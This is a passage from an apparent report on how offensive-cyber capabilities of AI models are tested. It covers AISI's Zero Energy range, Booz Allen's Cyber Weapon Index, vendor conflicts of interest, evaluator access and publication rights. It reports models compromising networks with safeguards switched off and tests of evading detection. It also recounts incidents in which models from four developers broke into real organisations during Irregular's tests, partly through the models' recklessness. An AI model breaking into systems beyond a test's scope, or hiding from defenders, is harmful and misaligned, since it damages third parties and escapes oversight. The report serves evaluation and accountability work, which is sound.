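The error let the models skip breaking in from outside, so the test doesn't show whether they could do that to a careful company. It matters much less for measuring what they can do once inside, and it makes the comparison with The Last Ones fairer, since AISI's earlier ranges began inside the network on purpose. Misconfigured routers are realistic, but a range with an accidental weakness is still a different test from the one AISI meant to run. The next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

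Several other simplifications made the attack easier:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the released versions.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login credentials, because they didn't work well on its virtual machines.
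- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The problem with the Windows features comes from a choice AISI made for realism. AISI uses virtual machines because it could not otherwise include Windows, but here they left Zero Energy without a defence that real companies can use. A buyer should ask which protections a supplier had to disable to make its range run.

Other simplifications may have made the attack harder. AISI kept internet access off, so the models couldn't look anything up. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The lack of cloud services is probably the biggest difference from a real network. AISI says that a network entirely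 on a company's own premises is unusual today, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do against the cloud systems that most companies use to manage their accounts.

### What the results say about real companies

AISI's conclusions have become stronger as its ranges have become harder. After the first completion of The Last Ones, it said Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once it had access to the network. In May, after both early ranges had been completed, it said the evidence still didn't show how models would perform against defended company systems. After Zero Energy, AISI concluded that the two Astra models could compromise a more secure network without human help. It does not claim to know whether they could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

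AISI also calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the model could improve them. This is right about the models' ability on this network but would be wrong as a forecast for real companies, where a competent security team might well stop a model that succeeded 12 times out of 12 on a network nobody was monitoring.

The NCSC published its own interpretation of the result on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which KBY Technologies summarises in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that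 don't meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard, or the more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework.

That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though it may be a little too mild for badly protected companies. Zero Energy had more protection than they do, and the models got through it every time. Success there might not carry over to other networks, because Zero Energy was small and had no cloud systems, but badly protected companies are closer to The Last Ones, which models were completing in the spring.

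Recent attacks also suggest weakly defended ranges are still relevant. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited known weaknesses, using AI to attack faster, more cheaply and more persistently, often with openly available models. A buyer who wants to estimate the harm a model could do next month might therefore learn more from an ordinary, neglected network than from a well-defended one. Zero Energy is the better test of whether good security would still protect the companies that have it.

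For those companies, the main uncertainty is detection. The NCSC thinks attacks like these would probably be detectable, but that helps only if someone responds in time. A median run of 15.4 hours gives a round-the-clock security team a reasonable chance to respond, but not a company whose only administrator is away for the weekend, even if its software records every step of the attack.

Results from Zero Energy can't show how detectable the models are. AISI gave them only an objective, and there was no security team to catch them, so they had little reason to be careful. Even if their logs are full of obvious signs of an attack, a model told to stay hidden might not leave the same signs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason for concern. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 smaller tasks in one of the company's suites at least once, and evading detection is among the skills that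 the suite covers. But avoiding an alert in a short exercise is much easier than staying unnoticed for 15 hours, so evaluators need a range with active defenders to find out whether a model can do that.

### How long a range stays useful

The Last Ones worked well as a measure of models released over about a year and a half. GPT-4o completed very little of it, Opus 4.6 got about halfway with a large budget, and none of them finished. The range lost most of its value for comparing the best models within weeks of Mythos Preview finishing it.

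Zero Energy never had such a period. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Some news coverage contrasted the five months spent building the range with the five hours the fastest solution took, but as Thesis9 notes, that compares making a test with passing it. Human experts wouldn't need five months to break into Zero Energy either.

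The five-month build time matters for planning because models improve quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier it had estimated 8 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. By the time a range that takes five months to build is ready, the best models will be able to handle tasks at least twice as long as when work began. Buyers should set the difficulty for the models they expect at delivery, and probably make it harder still.

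A range can also be too hard to be informative. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy and its two successors succeeded in every completed run, so the range clearly separated the generations but did not show how close GPT-5.6 Sol had come to succeeding. On The Last Ones, AISI could have measured partial progress by counting steps. Removing the planted route makes a network more realistic but partial success harder to score, because there is no agreed list of steps to count. Evaluators can still record which parts of the network a model reached, but they have to decide how much each part is worth.

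Irregular tested the same models on FrontierCyber, its suite of challenges at several levels of difficulty, which uses real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Having several levels lets the suite measure how much the models improved and leaves room to measure better ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty don't always match how difficult the challenges are for AI.

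A single network can't provide that kind of spread, but its owner can change its defences. AISI can correct the router, restore the missing Windows protections if it finds a way to run them, and add defenders. Each change would make Zero Energy harder, and comparing results before and after would show how much that defence helped, which is useful to companies as well as evaluators.

Zero Energy still has some use in its present form. Completion rates no longer separate the two Astra models, but the newer one solved the range in just over a third of the time and at about 40% of the cost. AISI also plans to use the range to test models from other developers, which it hasn't yet done.

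Zero Energy may be most useful for testing models that are behind the leaders. The NCSC expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, and developers can't switch off access to these models or monitor their use once people have downloaded them. If AISI tests each new one on Zero Energy, it will see fairly directly when they reach that level.

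## Allowing for the vendor's commercial interests

Almost everyone who builds, sells or commissions a cyber test gains more from some results than from others. That can bias a test without anyone being dishonest, because a company can change a score substantially through reasonable choices about which tasks to include, how long a model may try and whether its safeguards are on. A buyer who knows which results would benefit the company can tell which of these choices to check first.

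| Who | What it gains from | Which way that pushes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Range seller | Attention, and being seen as the standard test | Usually towards low scores, because a hard range looks better than an easy one |
| Security firm | Alarm about AI attacks | Towards high scores |
| Testing company | Repeat orders from the developers it tests | Towards whatever the customer hopes for |
| Developer preparing a release | Avoiding delays and extra protections | Towards low scores |
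| Developer advertising a model | Looking more capable than its rivals | Towards high scores |

Companies that sell cyber ranges can benefit when AI models score low on them. SpecterOps tells buyers that ordinary CTFs suit AI models' short-term memory and that its own larger networks expose the models' limits, so a low score on one of its ranges helps to sell it. Hack The Box also sells training to people, which gives it another reason to welcome low scores. Its conclusion that human experts were still far ahead suited that business, and its turn limit and default safety settings tended to lower the models' scores.

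A testing company can have commercial reasons both to understate and to exaggerate danger. It wants its customers to come back, which is a reason to be lenient with their models, but its investors are betting that AI will become more dangerous. When Irregular (2025) announced its funding, it warned that the risks were "more advanced than most realize". A company in this position could satisfy both groups by describing AI in general as alarming and each customer's model as manageable. Irregular's public record doesn't fit that pattern, since the company reported a sharp increase in cyber capability in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the report did not contradict the customer, because OpenAI itself had said it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

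A high score can lead a developer to restrict its own work. In response to its own finding, OpenAI paused internal work involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, restricted network and tool access, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. But high scores also help sell models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary, calls developers' own benchmark tables "marketing collateral first and comparison tools second". A developer might reasonably want high scores for finding vulnerabilities, which defenders will pay for, and low scores for whatever its capability threshold describes. A buyer should therefore ask which purpose a test was meant to serve.

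### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells technology for defence and national security, is the clearest case of a security firm publishing a test that could help its sales. On 2 September 2026, it used a single press release to launch both the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks AI models by hacking ability, and Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI (Booz Allen, 2026).

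Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, without extra tools or a supporting harness. The index is the average of two scores. One measures how well the model finds vulnerabilities in software without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets through a Windows network, in seven stages from first exploration to full administrative control, with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen based the network scores on traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors instead of the models' own reports of what they did, which is a strength. It repeated each test but does not say how many times.

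Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80, far ahead of Grok-4.5 with 49. Mythos gained administrative control in every attempt when it had a login, and it was the only model to succeed without one. This led to the headline that only one of the 18 models could carry out a whole attack. Yet according to the same report, four models reached full control. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, noticed the mismatch and inferred from another chart that a model probably had to succeed reliably to get full marks. Both counts are defensible, but they give quite different impressions of how far the danger has spread.

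The vulnerability scores are also hard to interpret. Booz Allen says that American, Chinese, open and closed models all did almost perfectly at finding a planted vulnerability, but eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero. Booz Allen doesn't explain how it combines this easy test with the hard one, which used a real flaw in a large software library. On the hard test, only Anthropic's leading models identified the flaw, and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. Booz Allen acknowledges that this gives defenders some time, so not everything in the report is alarming.

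Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and found that it "rivaled" Mythos. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Sonnet as the model ranked 15th and describes the harness as cheap. If a harness can improve a model's performance that much, the ranking is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because a serious attacker would use one. Booz Allen similarly says organisations should assess the whole system, not just the model.

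There is little evidence for this important finding. Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness, no price, no number of runs and no description of the software. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 27 on the network test without a harness, against 86 for Mythos, so the improvement must have been very large. A better harness helped much less in PACEbench. Some of Sonnet's improvement may have come from fewer refusals, since the report notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out in another.

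Booz Allen also overstates the finding. It admits that it doesn't know what Chinese or openly available models could do with a good harness, then says its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations of model and harness already exist. That may be true, but the only model it names as having improved with a good harness is Anthropic's.

Two other omissions matter to anyone using the index. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and describes sensors that recorded the attacks, but it doesn't mention anyone responding to them. Sanabria assumed there were no active defenders. He also complained that the report left out costs, since an attack that is possible but expensive may not appeal to criminals. AISI published costs for Zero Energy, so it is reasonable to expect them here.

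The first ranking stood for about a week, until Booz Allen tested more models and GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos as a reliable finisher. A later edition of *The Offensive Frontier* reproduces the original report unchanged and adds an addendum that supersedes the rankings where noted. This is good practice because readers can see what changed, but anyone quoting the index needs to give its date. The current index (Booz Allen, 2026) is dated 28 October and covers 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranks first, and three models have reached what the firm calls the "autonomous frontier".

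The October network scores for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 don't show what the models could do without restrictions. Both refused to attack because Booz Allen did not have the special accounts that might have allowed it. The October results also allow an early check on Booz Allen's September forecast that most models would be able to complete a whole attack within six months. Eight weeks after the forecast, three of 30 could.

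### What Booz Allen wants governments to do

The index measured how models without harnesses performed on one test network and two pieces of software. Booz Allen's recommendations cover much more than that. It wants binding deadlines for power, water, healthcare and other critical services to show through realistic exercises that they can withstand AI attacks. It also wants a permanent national programme for testing American and foreign models, and controlled access to powerful models for approved defenders. It urges organisations to adopt "counter AI" techniques, which deceive attacking models and slow them down.

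The test supports one of these proposals fairly directly, that evaluators should measure models together with their harnesses. It gives some support to regular testing, since the ranking changed so quickly. But Booz Allen did not test a hospital or a power company, and the index does not show whether binding deadlines would work better than voluntary standards or more money.

The recommendation to use counter AI is the most closely tied to a sale. Booz Allen says that its techniques reduced attackers' success by more than 95%, but doesn't say which models attacked, how often they tried or how often they succeeded without the techniques. A buyer should treat that number as advertising until Booz Allen publishes the experiment. The firm could probably also bid for exercises and a national testing programme, so it stands to gain from most of what it proposes.

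The vendor's commercial interest doesn't make the proposals bad. The NCSC, which has no product to sell, is also worried about organisations with weak security. When a public body and a vendor agree that there is a problem, the vendor's interest is less a reason to doubt the problem than to doubt that its product is the best solution.

### "World's first" and "neutral"

Hack The Box called its AI Range the world's first AI cyber range when it launched in December 2025. That is wrong in the ordinary sense of the words, because the British government had ordered networks for testing language models in March of that year, and Hack The Box itself had already supplied it with ranges. The claim might be true of a narrower category, such as ranges that any company can subscribe to for testing AI agents, but Hack The Box would need to define the category and compare launch dates. Even then, being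 first would not show that the range is good.

Irregular calls itself the world's first "frontier AI security lab". SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) is more careful, reporting that the company "pitches itself" this way. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says the company is pioneering a new category and is the first lab of its kind, which is an easy claim to make about a category the company named itself.

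Irregular's other claims are better evidence than a slogan because readers can check them more easily. It says OpenAI cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards (the safety documents OpenAI publishes with its models) for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and that Google DeepMind used Irregular's platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks. It also says Anthropic and the British government use SOLVE, its scoring framework. These claims show that demanding customers found the work useful, but not that the results were right.

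In its datasheet, SpecterOps promises no bias toward any "model architecture or vendor ecosystem", which means only that it doesn't favour one AI developer over another. That may well be true, since the firm doesn't make a competing model. But the same datasheet advertises the firm's offensive security services and training, which companies may want more of if they fear AI attacks. To support a broader claim of neutrality, a seller would have to disclose who owns it, how much of its income comes from each developer, what else it sells to developers, and whether they can change its conclusions. Using the same tasks and budgets for every customer would also help.

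### One supplier for several competitors

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023, under the name Pattern Labs. In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. It described its annual revenue only as "millions". ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* gives a reported valuation of $450 million, so the investors were mostly paying for future growth. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company, which had 50 employees, was raising more money at over three times that value, though the round was not final.

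Globes lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as customers, but it is hard to tell when each began to pay. Irregular was already calling OpenAI a partner in 2025, but Nevo told Globes in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", so the earlier work may have been on different terms. Readers of a published evaluation need to know whether the developer was paying the vendor, and on what terms, but they usually can't find out.

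Besides testing developers' models, Irregular also strengthens their defensive capabilities and helps train them to be safer, according to Nevo. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* reports that the company embeds with the developers' research labs. This closeness probably improves its tests, because its staff understand the models and see problems early. But when Irregular tests a model it has helped to train, it is partly assessing its own work.

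When competitors share a supplier, their models can attempt the same tasks with the same harness and budget, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect a difference in ability. The supplier also has a reason to be even-handed, because its other customers would object if it favoured one. And a supplier with four large customers depends less on each of them than a supplier with a single customer does.

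But comparing models can also hide a mistake in a shared test. If a faulty task makes success too hard for every model, every score will be too low, but the ranking may still be correct, and nobody comparing the models would notice anything odd. This matters because developers use capability thresholds to judge whether their own model has reached a fixed level, and they can't learn that by comparing it with other models on the same faulty test.

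Irregular has already had one fault of this kind, although it affected containment rather than scoring. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single issue at Irregular affected tests for all four developers. Irregular told them in late July, but the public learned in stages, and Google disclosed it last. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company would not say whether other clients had the same problem. A developer that shares a supplier with its competitors should insist that the supplier tell it promptly about faults found in the competitors' tests, even if the supplier has to leave out their names.

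### Reasons to trust the results anyway

Defenders of commercial testing can argue that a testing company that flattered its customers would eventually be caught, and its approval would then be worth little. Recent experience supports this argument only modestly. Nevo acknowledged that the bad publicity had not damaged Irregular, and Globes thought the reports had created a buzz around the business. Customers may forgive an operational mistake more readily than dishonesty. But a slightly lenient test is much harder to notice than a model breaking into real companies, and might go undetected for years.

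Developers also run their own tests and can compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm internal findings, add expertise and provide "methodological independence", meaning that someone else examines the model in a different way. Comparing results should catch many honest mistakes, but it is less effective against bias that the vendor and the developer share. A developer that wants to release a model has a strong reason to look for errors in an unexpectedly high score and much less reason to question a low one.

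Parallel tests by public institutes are more reassuring because the institutes don't sell anything to developers. For example, Irregular and AISI both found GPT-6 Astra well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations used different tasks and have different sources of income, so Irregular's commercial interests are unlikely to have produced the improvement.

The institutes aren't completely separate from the market, though. SpecterOps helped AISI build its ranges, and Irregular lists the British government as a partner. AISI also needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. AISI's evidence is still the best available check on a vendor's results, but a buyer should find out whether the same company helped build both tests before counting them as independent.

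The most practical reply is that there aren't enough skilled testers to exclude everyone with an interest. AISI reported from a meeting of national AI institutes that evaluators have limited money, people and time. Most people who can design a convincing attack on a company network work for security firms, and the firms that know most about AI models learned it by working for AI developers. A strict ban on commercial ties would probably leave buyers with less competent tests, whereas requiring disclosure has much smaller drawbacks and excludes nobody.

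### Published rules on independence

The strictest of the published rules is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also have laws on advanced AI, but they don't require independent audits.

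The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the Illinois law lets the developer pay the auditor but not make any payment depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have relevant expertise and be able to see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises further requirements for reporting and publishing the audit results.

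These rules cover audits of whether a developer complies with the law, and don't apply to a company the developer hires to run a cyber range. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that the law does require large developers' published reports on models to include a summary of outside evaluators' involvement. Readers would learn from this that a vendor took part, but not necessarily what it earned or what else it sold to the developer.

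McDermott also says that the only financial interest an auditor may have in the developer is payment for the service. A testing company with a large contract to run a developer's cyber evaluations might therefore have trouble qualifying as that developer's auditor, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest". Shared investors are another difficulty, because a venture capital firm may own part of both a tester and the developer it tests, even if neither company owns any of the other.

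Canada relies on disclosure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose any potential conflict of interest in producing or reporting their results. The guidance is not legally binding, and its minimum recommendations don't address who may pay or own an evaluator. Unlike the Illinois rules for auditors, however, it covers evaluators directly, including those that run cyber tests.

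Neither approach changes who pays the tester. Tech Policy Press argues that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and that they should be funded differently. If the money came from a fund that no single developer controlled, a tester could report bad news without risking its next order. But developers would still control access to unreleased models, so a tester would have some reason to stay on good terms with them.

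A buyer doesn't have to wait for any of this to become law. It can fix the fee before testing starts, pay the same whatever the score, ask the vendor to list its owners and its other business with the developer, and publish that list beside the result. These steps would let readers see that a vendor has a reason to favour a customer it hopes to keep, but they wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

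## Settling who may see and publish what

A buyer that wants to publish anything about a test, even a list of the vendor's other business with the developer, may need permission from several parties. The company that made the tasks wants to keep them secret so it can reuse them. The developer wants to protect a model it may not have released yet. Some details would also help attackers or identify an organisation that a model has broken into.

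| Restriction | Who imposes it | What it can keep out of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Licence over the tasks | Training platform or range builder | Flags, solutions, network layouts, the names of the exercises |
| Confidentiality over the model | Developer | The model's name, its design and training, how its safeguards work |
| Security | Whoever holds the details | Working attacks, unrepaired weaknesses, stolen passwords, the names of victims |

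All these restrictions can apply to a transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning and actions during a run. Transcripts are therefore the hardest evidence to publish, though they are also the most useful for checking a result. When Anthropic found in July 2026 that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, it withheld most of the transcripts to protect those organisations and promised a lightly redacted version of only one. Irregular, which had built the tests, later recommended that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts.

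### What the training platforms allow

Paying for a training platform does not give a customer the right to test an AI model on it. Hack The Box's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 1 April, bars AI agents from the service. It also forbids using challenges, flags, hints or write-ups to train, evaluate or benchmark an AI model. The ban covers non-commercial research and material obtained through a third party. Hack The Box's *User Agreement* (2026) also prohibits helping others do these things, and treats a breach as infringement of the company's intellectual property. Both documents make an exception for customers whose separate agreement expressly allows such use.

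Hack The Box doesn't allow users to share solutions or hints for active challenges. Once a challenge has retired, meaning it no longer counts towards rankings, users may publish write-ups for education and discussion. Solutions to exercises reserved for business customers must always stay inside the customer's organisation. The AI ban still applies to evaluators who choose retired challenges, because permission to publish a write-up doesn't cover uses that the policy prohibits elsewhere.

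These rules give Hack The Box considerable control over what outsiders can learn about AI models' performance on its exercises. A researcher would need the company's permission to repeat its public benchmark. The company has a good reason to ban training on its exercises, because training would contaminate them, but banning evaluation as well makes it harder to check the scores it publishes.

TryHackMe, a London-based training platform, introduced similar rules on 28 August (TryHackMe, 2026). Users may publish write-ups only for exercises the company has marked as retired. They may ask an AI assistant to explain a concept, but they may not let an agent work through the platform unless it uses an interface TryHackMe provides for that purpose. TryHackMe also forbids using its content to train, evaluate or benchmark AI, and its policy includes no exception for customers with a special contract.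 The company could presumably grant an exception, but a buyer should get it in writing.

PentesterLab, which teaches web hacking, bans even more. Its *Terms and Conditions* (2026), last updated on 12 June, forbid customers to use its exercises to score AI models or other automated security tools, or to build a benchmark or leaderboard. Another copy of the terms, apparently older, bars customers from using PentesterLab's content to train or develop AI but doesn't mention benchmarking. The company may have added the benchmarking ban as AI testing became more common.

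These public terms matter most to independent researchers, because a developer or institute that commissions a test can negotiate its own contract. The contracts between range vendors and AI developers are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon, for example, may publish a low score from Hack The Box, name the exercises its model failed or release a transcript. A buyer should settle these publication rights before signing.

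### What the evaluator may see of the model

A vendor can report only what it knows, and developers often tell outside testers little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They propose three access levels:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, and receives minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
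- **AL2:** The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receives substantial information. This might suit a release with a large jump in capability.
- **AL3:** The evaluator has full access to the model's internals, can train it further and receives comprehensive information. This might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

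The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't explain what that means in practice.

A vendor can run a cyber range with AL1 access to the model, even if the developer has switched off the safeguards, because the model only has to send commands and read the results. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's written reasoning at this level, which helps them tell whether the model refused a task or lacked the skill to do it. Minimal information limits a vendor more than AL1 access does. If the vendor doesn't know how the tested version differs from the release version, it can report a score but can't say much about what the score means for the release.

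Testers are often short of time too. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models pursue hidden goals, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would be enough for Irregular's usual tests, which take two or three days, but would leave little time to investigate a strange result.

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator might work out a model's size and design, learn how to get round its safeguards, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. Irregular's customers compete with each other, so they have particular reason to worry about the last of these. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements can probably keep these risks manageable. But a non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from reporting bad news, so it should specify what the evaluator may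 publish as well as what must stay secret.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a more detailed way to decide what to share. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops with developers, evaluators and other experts. Its central tool is a matrix of access and risk. The matrix covers six types of access, which range from sending prompts to using the model's internals, training data or computing infrastructure. For each type, it rates the severity of seven risks:

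- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safety measures
- accidental exposure
- compromised login details
- access that continues when it should have ended

The report then matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assigns each protection to the developer, the evaluator or both. This could help a buyer when a developer refuses access on general security grounds, because they can discuss which kind of access is dangerous and what would make it safer.

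Google supported the project, and Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo took part. The matrix mainly covers dangers to the model and to the developer's secrets, as one would expect from a project about evaluators' access. It is less useful for preventing models under test from attacking outsiders, as some did in incidents that became public a few months later.

### Who controls the final report

An evaluator may have excellent access and still be unable to publish what it finds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

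According to METR (2026), OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed its emphasis and tone. They disclosed this, so readers know that the wording is not entirely independent.

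The report also opens with a short statement that, except where the investigators noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets and helps readers judge whether the redactions matter. An evaluator should secure the right to make one before it starts work, while it can still decline the job.

In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI announced longer-term arrangements. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, described Anthropic's terms. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential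 information and request delays.

Anthropic's terms seem to give the evaluator a stronger right to publish, while OpenAI's bring in a wider range of expertise. Delaying publication can be justified if someone needs time to fix a weakness, but a report published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it. Anthropic promises to keep redactions narrow, but removing a single number can remove the main evidence for a conclusion.

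A buyer shouldn't assume that a company running a cyber range has similar rights. Irregular is not among OpenAI's four assessors, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish than it gives METR.

### How the Irregular incidents became public

The importance of these terms became clear in the summer of 2026, after models from four developers had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the relevant developers in late July. The public didn't learn that Google was one of them until 18 September.

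| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What became public | What a reader could not yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models had broken into three organisations during Irregular's tests | That other developers were affected, and that Anthropic had missed a fourth incident |
| 4 August | OpenAI | An OpenAI model had broken into a real website, and other developers had related incidents | Which developers they were, apart from Anthropic |
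| 5 August | Meta | A Meta model had broken into another company | Whether any more developers were affected |
| Before 18 September | Irregular | The same faulty scenario had affected "a few" customers | That Google was one of them |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini had broken into three companies in May | What the contracts had allowed each company to say |

Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July, told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July, naming Irregular but not the victims. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's own models were involved.

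Anthropic published its first account quickly, but the account was incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, but it now gave more weight to the models' own recklessness and biased reasoning. Publishing quickly was probably still the right choice, because other developers and the public learned of the problem early, and Anthropic corrected its account when it knew more.

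OpenAI (2026) mentioned related incidents at other developers but didn't name them. The next day, Meta confirmed that it was one of them. The technology writer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a dated record of such incidents, credits The Information with breaking that story. The Information's report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed people who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) pointed out that Meta had not named the model.

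Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. In the meantime, even politicians had to rely on journalists for basic facts. A letter about the incident from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cited press coverage for what kind of test Meta's model had been taking.

By 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) could list Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not Google. Irregular said in its own account that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. It also wrote in the same post that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second phrase was more accurate, but a reader who noticed only the first would have thought the list was complete.

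Irregular's account also differs from Anthropic's on how far the problem extended. Irregular traced it to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic had said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the scenario that affected several customers, but its post doesn't make this clear.

Google confirmed its incidents after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Willison noted that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the companies as real.

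That is a reasonable argument about the harm to those companies, but others also had an interest in knowing. Several developers relied on Irregular's tests, and some runs had not taken place under the conditions the developers expected. Anyone judging those tests needed to know how many customers the problem had affected. Security was not a strong reason to stay silent either, since Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July.

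Irregular may have needed Google's consent to name it. But it could probably have said that another customer had yet to comment, which would have corrected the false impression without identifying anyone. It had a better reason to withhold the name of the fictional company in its scenario. A real company had the same name, so publishing it would have identified a victim.

A buyer can reduce the risk of a similar delay by agreeing with the vendor in advance when it may disclose a fault and which details it may include. The agreement should let the vendor report the number of affected customers even if some of them don't want to be named.

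### What a report can state without revealing a task

A report can include several items from published guidance without giving away a task. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues provide a vocabulary for describing what access the evaluator had, what the developer told the evaluator and how long the work could take. They also cite AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. The redaction statement by Wijk and colleagues is a useful model for telling readers whether anything important is missing.

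AI developers have safely disclosed more than this. In their accounts of the Irregular incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI said who ran the tests, whether the usual safeguards were on, and what the models had been told about internet access. Anthropic also named the released models involved and said how many runs it had reviewed. A vendor could include the same facts in an ordinary test report without revealing a flag, a solution or the layout of a network.

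Readers still couldn't check the score from these facts alone. An independent reviewer has to examine the tasks and transcripts in confidence, and the report can include the reviewer's name and whether they agreed with the result.

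## Checking whether the model could have known the answers

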